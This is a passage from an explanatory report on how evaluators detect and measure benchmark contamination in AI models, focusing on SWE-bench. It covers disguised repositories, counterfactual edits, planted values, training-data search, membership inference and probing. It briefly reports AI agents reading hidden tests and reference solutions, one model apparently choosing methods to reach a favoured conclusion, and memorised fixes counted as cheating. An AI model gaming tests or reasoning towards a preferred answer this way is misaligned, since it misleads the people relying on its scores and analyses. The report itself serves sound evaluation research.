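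Names can also let an agent draw on general knowledge, even if it has never seen the task. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) generated two sets of more than 6,000 linked pages with the same facts and links. One set used real names and the other invented ones, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. An agent had to get from one page to another within 30 steps, only by following links or going back. The correct routes were identical in both sets.

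When the agents could see only the links, GPT-5-mini and the Kimi-K2 models did about 30 points better with the real names, and the other models about 20 points better. Letting the agents read the pages as well narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini-2.0-Flash, but did not close it. The agents' visible reasoning helps explain the gap. On the way to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, its reasoning included at least one name that no visited page had mentioned in 48% of its steps.

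Gu and colleagues generated the navigation tasks themselves, so memorised solutions probably don't explain a gap this large. Renaming can therefore lower an agent's score by 20 or 30 points by removing useful general knowledge. The figures don't carry over to SchrodingerRepo, because invented personal names are a harsher change than `LedgerSuite` and finding a route through an encyclopedia is a different task from fixing a bug. But they make it risky to treat SchrodingerRepo's 6 to 14 points as the share of the score that came from memorised fixes.

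### When the remembered answer is wrong

The evaluator learns more from a counterfactual edit because the wrong answers are informative too. If an agent keeps giving the old answer after the evidence has changed, it is probably answering from memory.

Anthropic altered 100 items from CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, after finding most of the question-and-answer pairs in its training data. It edited each item's question or image by hand so that the correct answer changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

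The result rules out heavy reliance on memorised answers, which would have pulled the scores down. But all three models improved, which suggests that the new questions were somewhat easier or clearer, and an easier set could hide a modest benefit from memory. With 100 questions and a true score around 86%, sampling error alone is about 3.5 points. Giving both sets to people, as *LiveBrowseComp* did with its search questions, would help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of memory.

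Some benchmarks are hard to alter in this way. Anthropic also found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test built from exams and textbooks, in its training data. Few of the questions had obvious variants of equal difficulty, so Anthropic left the benchmark out of the system card.

A drop in score after a counterfactual edit also needs careful interpretation. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about the introduction of each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping totals correct and events in order. They tested models that were given the document, not agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of the questions correctly with the real documents and 92.30% with the invented ones.

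The replacements changed the answers to some questions but not others. On questions that needed reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points where the answer changed and only 1.7 where it did not, and the smaller loss could be chance. If unfamiliar names had only made the documents harder to read, scores should have fallen in both groups. Yet the models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, and it made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's errors on the reasoning questions with changed answers.

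Tighidet and colleagues infer that models rarely recite a stored fact instead of reasoning. Their evidence is good for the invented documents but weaker for the real ones. A text about an invented space programme is unlikely to prompt a model to recall the dates of Apollo, whereas the original text names Apollo. Documents that mix real and invented details are a tougher test, because familiar names appear beside false facts. Accuracy was lower when about half of the details were invented than when all of them were.

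*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of change to data that an agent analyses. The researchers gave a GPT-5.2-Codex agent 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran the agent 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on a version with every column shuffled independently. Shuffling destroyed any relationship between the columns, so the data no longer supported a yes. In some runs of both kinds, they also replaced the column names with labels such as `feature1` so that the agent could not recognise the variables.

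For five datasets, the agent leaned towards "yes" on the real data and gave clearly different answers on the shuffled data, so those conclusions must have depended on the numbers, whatever it already believed. For a dataset on Californian schools, it averaged 55.8 on the real data, a weak "yes", but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave on the shuffled data. For the other five, it leaned towards "no" on the real data. The check reveals little about its use of the data in those cases, since "no" may be the right answer for both versions.

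An agent's reliance on prior belief can be harder to spot when the belief is correct. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang kept the numbers identical but labelled the exposure as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or X. The exposure did cause cancer in these data, but agents could hide the effect by wrongly adjusting for follow-up visits and medication use, which came after the exposure. GLM-5.2 found harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no conclusions did not change with the label.

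GLM-5.2 had a perfect record on alcohol, but its vaccine runs cast doubt on whether good analysis explained it. Yang therefore built a second dataset in which the exposure had no effect and the same faulty adjustment created a false one, so the belief that alcohol causes cancer now favored the wrong answer. GLM-5.2 chose the faulty adjustment in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs, compared with 40% of the alcohol runs and 72% of the vaccine runs in the first dataset. Its choice of method shifted with the result the method would produce, which is hard to explain if the agent was following the data. An evaluator who tested only the harmful exposure under the alcohol label would have missed this shift.

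Counterfactual edits work only if the evaluator knows the new right answer. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) altered the news, prices and indicators given to five stock-trading agents built on GPT-4o, an older model. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same, and the paper treated this as proof that the agents were reciting memorised patterns. But many of the alterations may not have changed the best prediction. An agent that nearly always predicted that prices would rise would also score high on this measure, whether or not it remembered anything.

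### Values that no model could have learned

A random value removes most of the doubt about whether the agent learned the answer in training. An eight-character hexadecimal code has 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so an agent that reproduces the code almost certainly read it somewhere during the run.

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) uses random strings to test whether coding agents can use notes from earlier work. Each of the 60 tasks has three sessions. An early session might record a reviewer's rule that future exports must contain a particular marker. In the last session, the agent must write code that reproduces the marker exactly, but the marker appears only in the notes from earlier sessions, not in the instructions or files. Singh ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold three times per task, for 180 runs per condition. The agent passed 21 runs without notes and 89 with word-for-word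 notes. In a later repeat, it passed 21 and 82, respectively.

The agent passed 21 runs without notes, even though nobody could guess the planted value. Of these passes, 18 came from two types of task that evidently did not need the value. These tasks tested whether the agent would reject a false lesson or hold back when the evidence was thin, and an agent with no notes had nothing to mislead it. With word-for-word notes, the agent failed all 18. On the other 162 runs, it passed 3 without notes and 89 with them, a context gain of 53 points, compared with 38 across all runs. Evaluators who plant a value should therefore also run the task without it, to confirm that the task depends on it.

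Planted values do not protect against leaks. Singh threw out the benchmark's first results after an audit found that agents could read files outside their task folder, including the hidden tests and reference solutions. Later runs used containers without those files.

Failures are less informative, because the agent failed 73 times with the notes even on the 162 runs that appeared to need them. Some of these failures may be ordinary programming errors, since the agent could edit code in its container but not run Python there. Searching the failed patches for the marker would show which agents found and used it.

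A planted value also doesn't show whether the rest of the fix came from the information the agent was given. In the altered version of django-11451, an agent could copy the random code from the documentation into the log message and still write the two lines for the missing username from memory. To test both parts, the evaluator would have to plant the value and change the required behaviour in the same task. The evaluator also needs to replace the random code for each new round of testing, since a published benchmark can end up in the next model's training data.

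## How can one tell that a model has already seen a task?

An agent that does worse in a disguised repository may have been relying on a memorized fix or just on a good knowledge of Django. To distinguish the two, evaluators can look for signs that the task itself was in the model's training data. How they can do this depends on what they have access to. A developer can search the training data, anyone with the model's weights can examine the probabilities it assigns to a text, and most outsiders can only send prompts and read the replies.

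### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the task. Copies often differ in layout or break off early, so developers usually search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, instead of whole documents. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, take every run of 13 tokens in a text and calculate

η = (13-grams that also occur in the training data) / (all 13-grams in the text)

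One benchmark treats a text as unseen if η, its overlap with the training data, is below 20%. An earlier benchmark set the limit at 80%, so a text could share most of its wording with the training data and still count as unseen.

Small changes in wording defeat this search. A 100-token text contains 88 overlapping runs of 13 tokens, and changing every 13th token, seven in total, alters all of them.

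For coding tasks, the developer also has to search the training data for the fix itself. Every copy of Django made since the fix for django-11451 contains that fix, so the training data can include the answer without including anything from SWE-bench. The fix adds two lines totalling nine words, so a 13-word run has to include some of the surrounding code, and only runs that cross the new lines distinguish the fixed version from the old one.

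In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for semantic duplicates, training texts that pose or solve a benchmark problem in different words. One task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution uses a stack, while a duplicate in the training data uses a function that calls itself. Although the two programs look different, having learned one helps a model write the other.

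The team searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what they train on. They took 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model converted each text into a vector, and the team picked out the training texts whose vectors were closest to each benchmark task. A language model then judged whether each pair were duplicates. Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the tasks from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Standard filters removed very few of the duplicate pairs:

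| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap, as used for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character match, as used for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Spiesberger and colleagues consider their counts lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining text and their judge missed some duplicates. For CodeForces, false positives could matter more. The judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. Each problem had at least 100 candidate matches, so if the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 1.4% would flag three-quarters of the problems even if no duplicates existed. A second, stronger judge rechecked the flagged pairs, and the 75.9% figure depends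 heavily on that judge's accuracy. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the closest matches there were duplicates.

The search also found that one of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team has since corrected the error.

To find out whether semantic duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to between 85.7% and 87.9%, and it rose just as much on the questions that had no duplicates. Training on texts that were merely similar made almost no difference. In a more realistic test, they mixed in duplicates at the rate they had estimated from the Olmo data, four per question in every 10,000 training examples.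 Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unduplicated questions than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell during training. The effect was far from universal, and duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles did not help at all.

The MuSR result means that a model can gain an advantage on a task even if no version of that task was in its training data. A search that checks tasks one at a time will not detect this advantage.

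Benchmark writers can make copies easier to find by adding a canary string, a long random code that appears in every benchmark file and nowhere else. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the code, and a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on such a document. OpenAI recommends strict filtering on canary strings, along with password protection for published benchmarks. But people who paraphrase a task or discuss it online usually leave the code out, so filtering misses those copies. Nor could a canary in SWE-bench's files have marked the Django repository, where the fix was already public. A model that can't complete the code may still have seen the tasks.

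### Measuring how expected the text is

Without the training data, evaluators can try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Language models assign a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and training on a text usually raises those probabilities. A high average isn't enough, because a model also finds plain, predictable prose easy. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) therefore proposed looking only at the tokens the model found most surprising. An unseen text probably contains a few words that the model did not expect at all, and a text from the training data probably contains fewer of them. The score, called Min-K% Prob, is

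Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum covers the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and E is the number of those tokens. Suppose K is 20 and a text has ten tokens. If the two least expected tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.9. If they have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, it is −0.6, and the evaluator would be more inclined to think that the model had seen the text.

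Researchers usually grade these methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many earlier tests compared texts from different periods, such as Wikipedia text from before 2017 and from after 2023, so a method could do well by telling old writing from new. Shi and colleagues used OLMo 2's public training data to match the training and unseen texts on wording and, where they could, on date and quality. A classifier that used only the words, without access to the model, then did no better than chance.

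On these matched texts, the best of 18 methods reached an AUC of 0.68, and Min-K% Prob reached 0.66. The best method that used no labelled examples was one of the oldest and simplest. It adjusts the model's probabilities for how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. When Shi and colleagues dropped the matching, individual methods' AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, in either direction. Results also varied with the type of text. The better methods averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 0.59 on Python code and 0.61 on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. SWE-bench tasks are much more like the last two.

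A score that is weak for one text can become useful when evaluators average it over a whole benchmark. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods of this kind on 25 models, and they gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. One part of the study tested methods on 32 cases involving sets of 2,000 documents, and the model had trained on the set in half of them. LLM Dataset Inference, which compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model cannot have seen, was right in 28 of these cases. CoDeC flagged every set as training data, so it was right only in the 16 cases where the model had trained on the set.

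The more successful method needs a good comparison set, and Zarzecki and colleagues found that it raises false alarms when the two sets differ in ways other than whether the model has seen them. This is a serious obstacle for SWE-bench Verified. Bug reports written after the model's release are certainly unseen, but they concern newer code, and nobody has filtered them the way reviewers filtered Verified.

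An audit that finds nothing may also have been too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest share of exposed tasks that an audit will detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of tasks, and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen tasks, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen tasks' scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC of 0.59 for Python code gives an e of about 0.32. For the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, α is about 35%. If the model had seen a quarter of the benchmark, the audit would miss it more than 40% of the time. Audits probably perform worse than these figures suggest, because the formula assumes a large supply of clean comparison tasks, and Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable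 for small audits.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, can weaken the signal further. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* by applying reinforcement learning to models they had deliberately contaminated.

### Questioning the model

Most commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, with few or no token probabilities. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared several membership inference methods that use only text and found AUCs of about 0.5 for all of them, which is no better than chance.

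*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on open models from judging whole datasets. The method has a model predict single tokens of a document, first from the preceding text alone and then with extracts from similar documents placed in front. The extracts tend to improve predictions on unfamiliar text, because they reveal its style and vocabulary, but tend to interfere when the model has memorised the text. Across 11 open models, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95, although the unseen datasets were also newer, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

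It did not carry over to leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly answered as a chat assistant would instead of continuing the document, and they produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. The scores for two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6 did not clearly separate well-known datasets from new ones. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that the extracts barely change their predictions. They also conclude that outputs alone cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data.

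OpenAI tested for this more directly on SWE-bench Verified, after GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details that the model it was questioning should not have known. It could change the question, the system prompt and the opening words of the reply, depending on what had worked. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared, from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI's researchers reviewed the examples they published.

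In the exchange about django-11451, GPT-5's hint was part of the report's title, about a database query that shouldn't happen "when username is None". A competent programmer could guess from those words that the fix checks for a missing username. But GPT-5.2 wrote the fix's exact condition, which also covers the password, though the hint didn't mention one. This is fairly good evidence that the model had seen the fixed code. It doesn't show that the model had seen SWE-bench, because the same lines are in every later version of Django.

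The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence that a model has seen the solution than the example from Gemini. Given only the identifier django-11099, Gemini recalled the task, including the two-character change that fixes the bug. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. However, the fix for that task, astropy-13236, deleted those lines, so they were in Astropy before anyone wrote the fix, and Claude could have remembered them without seeing the solution. GPT-5's question had also already revealed that the fix stopped an automatic conversion.

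OpenAI published these examples without an overall rate. They support its conclusion that the models had seen at least some of the tasks, but they can't show whether the models had seen 5% of the benchmark or 50%. OpenAI also published no results for tasks newer than the models. Those results would have shown how often a model that never saw a task can still produce a convincing match when the questioner has the answer and 15 attempts. The closest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, where the same procedure found rarer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete patch.

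In the staged recall test by Chen and colleagues, experts did the questioning. After each round, they either revealed another piece of the bug report or stopped and asked for more specific details. The test showed some task-specific recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recall of parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%, which is at least 90 tasks.

Even the smaller figure may include some correct guesses. By the later rounds the model may have read most of a report, and a skilled programmer can sometimes write a line of the fix from a clear report alone. Patch content that appears in the first round is therefore much better evidence of memory than the same content in the last round.

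Questioning a model can also fail to reveal that it has seen a task. The model may decline to quote code, misunderstand the question, or recall the fix only when given the surrounding file.

### Comparing its answers

Evaluators can avoid leading questions by having the model solve the task and then examining the solution. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, five times each in separate sessions, with only the bug report and no code. Song reasoned that a model working out a fix will vary from one session to the next, while a model recalling one will keep producing the same patch. Each task received a contamination score:

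score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s)

In this formula, g is the average similarity between the five patches and the gold patch, d is how much the five differ from one another, and s is the standard deviation of their similarity to the gold patch. Song treated a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination. In separate runs, Song also applied the model's patches to the real repository and ran the tests. These are five of the nine tasks:

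| Task | Similarity to gold patch (g) | Difference between patches (d) | Score | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 5 of 5 |
| django-11099 | 0.911 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 5 of 5 |
| astropy-7606 | 0.283 | 0.002 | 0.641 | 0 of 5 |
| pytest-7571 | 0.414 | 0.581 | 0.529 | 0 of 5 |
| astropy-13236 | 0.297 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0 of 5 |

For django-11451, the model wrote the same correct patch five times, taking about 4.5 seconds each time and showing no visible reasoning. A patch has to match the lines around the change, and the model matched them without seeing the file, so it had at least memorised that part of Django. Together with the exact fix, this is stronger evidence that the model had seen the task than OpenAI's exchange is, because the model had no hint beyond the bug report.

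The scoring method is less convincing. Song reports that it perfectly separated contaminated tasks from genuine reasoning, but Song changed the grouping after seeing the scores. Astropy-13236 was first a suspected case because of OpenAI's example, and Song moved it to the genuine group after it scored 0.509. Under the original labels the separation was not perfect, because pytest-7571, a task with no earlier signs of contamination, scored slightly higher than astropy-13236. The new label may well be right, but OpenAI had tested the previous version of Claude, and varied answers don't prove that a model has never seen a task.

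Identical answers don't prove that a model has already seen a task. The fixes for django-11451 and django-11099 are tiny, and if a bug has one obvious repair, a capable model may write it the same way every time. Song chose the comparison tasks partly because fewer than half of the attempts on public leaderboards had solved them, so they were probably harder and left more room for variation. A fairer comparison would use tasks with equally short and easy fixes from after the model's training cutoff.

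A long solution is less likely than a short one to match the reference solution by coincidence. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' successful solutions with the reference solutions on tasks that involve reorganising code or writing tests. The expected changes in the reorganising tasks are about 30 times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified. The paper measures Jaccard similarity, which is the number of added lines that the two patches share divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. On the reorganising tasks, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

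The agents shared more of their added lines with the reference than the third to a half that Raghavendra and colleagues infer from the first two figures. If two patches are equally long, a Jaccard similarity of 0.51 means that they share about two-thirds of their lines, and 0.35 means about half. This overlap doesn't necessarily come from memory. An agent that moves existing code to a new file adds the same lines as anyone else who moves it, and many of the tasks specify the interface that the new code must have.

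Averages can also hide copying. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that memorised solutions would produce a cluster of scores near 1, but the published figures are means. An average of 0.51 could come from a third of the solutions being exact copies and the rest averaging about 0.27. The low test-writing figures are better evidence against widespread copying, though Raghavendra and colleagues accept that their check can't prove that the models never saw the solutions. It would help to have several programmers solve the same tasks independently, to show how similar two solutions normally are without copying.

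## How much of a score does earlier exposure explain?

On one SWE-bench task, Claude Mythos Preview devised, built and tested its own fix. Then, according to Anthropic, it seemed to recall the original fix and reproduced that fix's helper functions exactly. The model had very probably seen the task in training, but it might well have passed without that exposure because it already had its own solution.

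Showing that a model has seen some tasks therefore doesn't show how much its score would fall if it hadn't. The inflation of the score is

inflation = e × (p₁ − p₀)

where e is the share of tasks the model has seen, p₁ is its pass rate on those tasks, and p₀ is the pass rate it would have had on them without exposure. Chen and colleagues found models recalling parts of the patch or tests on more than 18% of SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a model has seen exactly 18% of the tasks and passes all of them. If it would have solved 90% of them anyway, exposure adds 1.8 points to its score. If it would have solved only 40%, exposure adds 10.8.

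The direct way to find p₀ is to train the same model again without the tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues could do this for small experiments with open models, but retraining a leading commercial model would be extremely expensive, so evaluators have to estimate the effect from the model they have.

### Dropping the suspicious tasks

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, and its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. To find out whether memorisation explained the lead, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that it was memorised. The model looked for distinctive comments and for word-for-word matches where a programmer could have written the code differently, and was instructed to discount overlap that any competent solver would produce. A simpler rule-based check searched for long matching comments.

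Anthropic dropped a task for every model if any model's attempt at it exceeded a chosen threshold, then recalculated the scores. It repeated this across the full range of thresholds on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, Multilingual and Pro. At its reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. The lead remained substantial at every threshold, although the scores became unstable once fewer than about 30 tasks were left. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain Mythos Preview's improvement.

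Less reassuringly, its charts also show that Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed roughly level as Anthropic loosened the filter and let flagged tasks back in, while the older models' rates fell. Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models could not solve on their own.

A post on the blog Philosophical Hacker objected that an imperfect detector can leave one model falsely ahead of another. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, model A solves 400 and model B solves the same 400 plus 50 more from memory. The detector flags 20 of those 50 and, by mistake, a tenth of the other 450. Removing the flagged tasks leaves 435, of which A solved 360 (82.8%) and B solved 390 (89.7%). B still leads by 6.9 points, entirely because of the 30 memorized tasks the detector missed.

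The filter in this example removes 13% of the tasks and narrows the lead by 3.1 points. Both figures fall within the ranges that Anthropic reported for its 0.7 threshold, so they alone can't rule out that the entire lead comes from memory.

Anthropic's filter also drops tasks that only the older models may have memorised. Anthropic calls this conservative, but it isn't for a comparison between models, because dropping a task that both models solved leaves B ahead by the same number of tasks out of a smaller total, which increases its percentage lead. In the example, B's lead would have fallen to 6.3 points if the detector had produced no false positives. With 45 tasks wrongly dropped, it fell only to 6.9.

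Trying every threshold partly answers the objection. The simulation that accompanies the objection, in kmdupr33's *anthropic-error*, has a stand-in for Opus 4.6 that solves about 80% of 500 tasks and a stand-in for Mythos Preview that also solves about half of the rest. The code raises the memorisation scores of those extra passes by between 0.1 and 0.65. These settings imply that Anthropic's filtering rule would shrink a false 10-point lead to about 4.5 points at the reference threshold of 0.7, and to less than 2 points at a stricter threshold of 0.4.

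Anthropic's lead did not disappear under strict filtering, which is evidence that at least some of it was real. But this inference depends on the auditor scoring memorised patches higher than original ones. A patch that reproduces the memorised logic of a fix in different code could get a low score, and then no useful threshold would remove the task.

To settle the matter, an evaluator needs the detector's error rates. Let s be the share of memory-dependent passes that it flags and f the share of other passes that it flags by mistake. If B alone solved N tasks and the detector flagged F of them, the number that depended on memory is about

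M = (F − fN) / (s − f)

In the example, N is 50, F is 20 and f is 0.1. The size of B's real lead depends on the share of memory-dependent passes the detector catches. If it catches 40%, M is 50 and the whole lead is false. If it catches 90%, M is about 19, and B has a real lead of about 31 tasks, or 6 points.

Anthropic published neither rate with its results. It could estimate f by running the auditor on tasks newer than the models, where every flag would be a false alarm. Even a careful auditor could wrongly remove many tasks, because one flagged attempt removes a task. If three models each make five attempts and the auditor wrongly flags 1% of attempts, independently of one another, it will remove about 14% of the tasks even if no model has memorised anything. Estimating s is harder. One option is to train a copy of a model on a set of known fixes, find the tasks that only this copy can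 pass, and count how many the auditor flags.

Anthropic's other argument is that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that are not in any training corpus. A model can't have memorised tasks it never saw, so the lead is very unlikely to come entirely from earlier exposure. The size of the lead on SWE-bench Pro also supports this conclusion. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%, a difference of about 178 tasks, on a benchmark where OpenAI's probing found fewer and milder signs of exposure.

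But Anthropic did not name the internal benchmarks or give their scores alongside the filter results, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains were as large as those on SWE-bench. A model can also be better than its predecessor and have memorised more. The evidence better fits the weaker of the two versions of Anthropic's conclusion, that memorisation is not a primary explanation for the improvement, and under that version memorisation could still explain several points.

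Later in 2026, Anthropic published less about its memorisation screening. When it announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it said that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench tasks and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without them, but the announcement gave no figures. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified for Mythos 5 and referred readers to the Mythos Preview card for memorisation screening. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 96.0% and mentioned no screen in its SWE-bench section. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 no longer reported SWE-bench Verified but still reported Pro and Multilingual.

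An outside test of Fable 5 suggests that the problem persisted. Endor Labs, a security company, ran the model in the Claude Code scaffold on 200 tasks from its own secure-coding benchmark. It confirmed what it calls cheating on 38 of them (19%) and attributed almost all of this to memorised fixes from the original projects. It also noted that no prompt instruction can prevent a model from remembering. Even if all 38 cases were correctly identified, the 19% is closer to a measure of e than of how much the score was inflated, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway.

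### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a fix written after its training ended. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the collection of tasks with such fixes. They started with about 450,000 code changes linked to bug reports, from more than 30,000 Python repositories. They kept changes that resolved a single report, changed 1 to 15 files and included tests. A language model then wrote installation instructions for each project, and software ran the tests to confirm that at least one failed before the human fix and passed after it. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

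For the benchmark, the team selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories and ran every model five times in the same simple scaffold. The team compares the date of each bug report and fix with the model's release date, and marks a result as potentially contaminated if it includes tasks from before the release. The release date is a cautious cutoff, because training ends some time before release.

The results below are for models from 2024 and early 2025, which are weak by current standards. Each figure is the average share of tasks solved over the five runs.

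| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

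Every model did worse on the newer tasks, and the March version of DeepSeek-V3's score fell by almost half. Badertdinov and colleagues conclude only that some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified might be inflated. They are right to be cautious, because the two benchmarks differ in more than the age of their tasks.

The newer tasks are probably less fair. Software engineers checked SWE-bench Verified by hand. That would have been impractical for 21,336 tasks, so Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to imitate the engineers' judgements. Its labels for whether a bug report was clear enough were correct in 79% of the validation examples, but always giving the most common label would have been correct in 80% (329 of 413). The team acknowledges that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the report alone, and an agent will fail those however good its memory is.

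The projects also differ in fame, and models have probably seen much more about SWE-bench's 12 projects in training than about an obscure repository. The newer tasks that Liang and colleagues took from the same projects as SWE-bench avoid most of this problem.

A task's difficulty and fame together can greatly affect a model's score. In SchrodingerRepo's tests, GPT-5.4-mini scored 30 points lower on newer SWE-rebench tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, but disguising the old repositories lowered its score by only 11 points. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap.

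Comparing older and newer tasks within SWE-rebench removes much of this difference, because the same pipeline produced both. Badertdinov and colleagues tested 13 model configurations on both the January tasks and the March and April tasks. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later tasks, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. The published percentages imply 117 tasks in the earlier period and 105 in the later one. With so few tasks, the standard error of the difference could be as much as 6 points, so GPT-4.1's drop may just mean that the later tasks happened to suit it less.

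The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 allow a more careful comparison. The December version came out before the January tasks or the March and April tasks existed, so any difference between its scores on the two groups must come from difficulty or chance. It scored 2.8 points higher on the March and April tasks. The March version, which could have been trained on the January tasks, scored 0.4 points lower on the later group. Its score relative to the December version therefore fell by 3.2 points on the tasks it was less likely to have been trained on. It led the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 2.6 points on the January tasks, but was slightly behind on the March and April tasks.

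Exposure would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because variation between runs alone gives the 3.2-point difference a standard error of about 2.5 points. The design is still better than a before-and-after comparison, because the older model's scores show how much harder or easier the later tasks are. With several hundred tasks in each period, it could detect a difference of this size.

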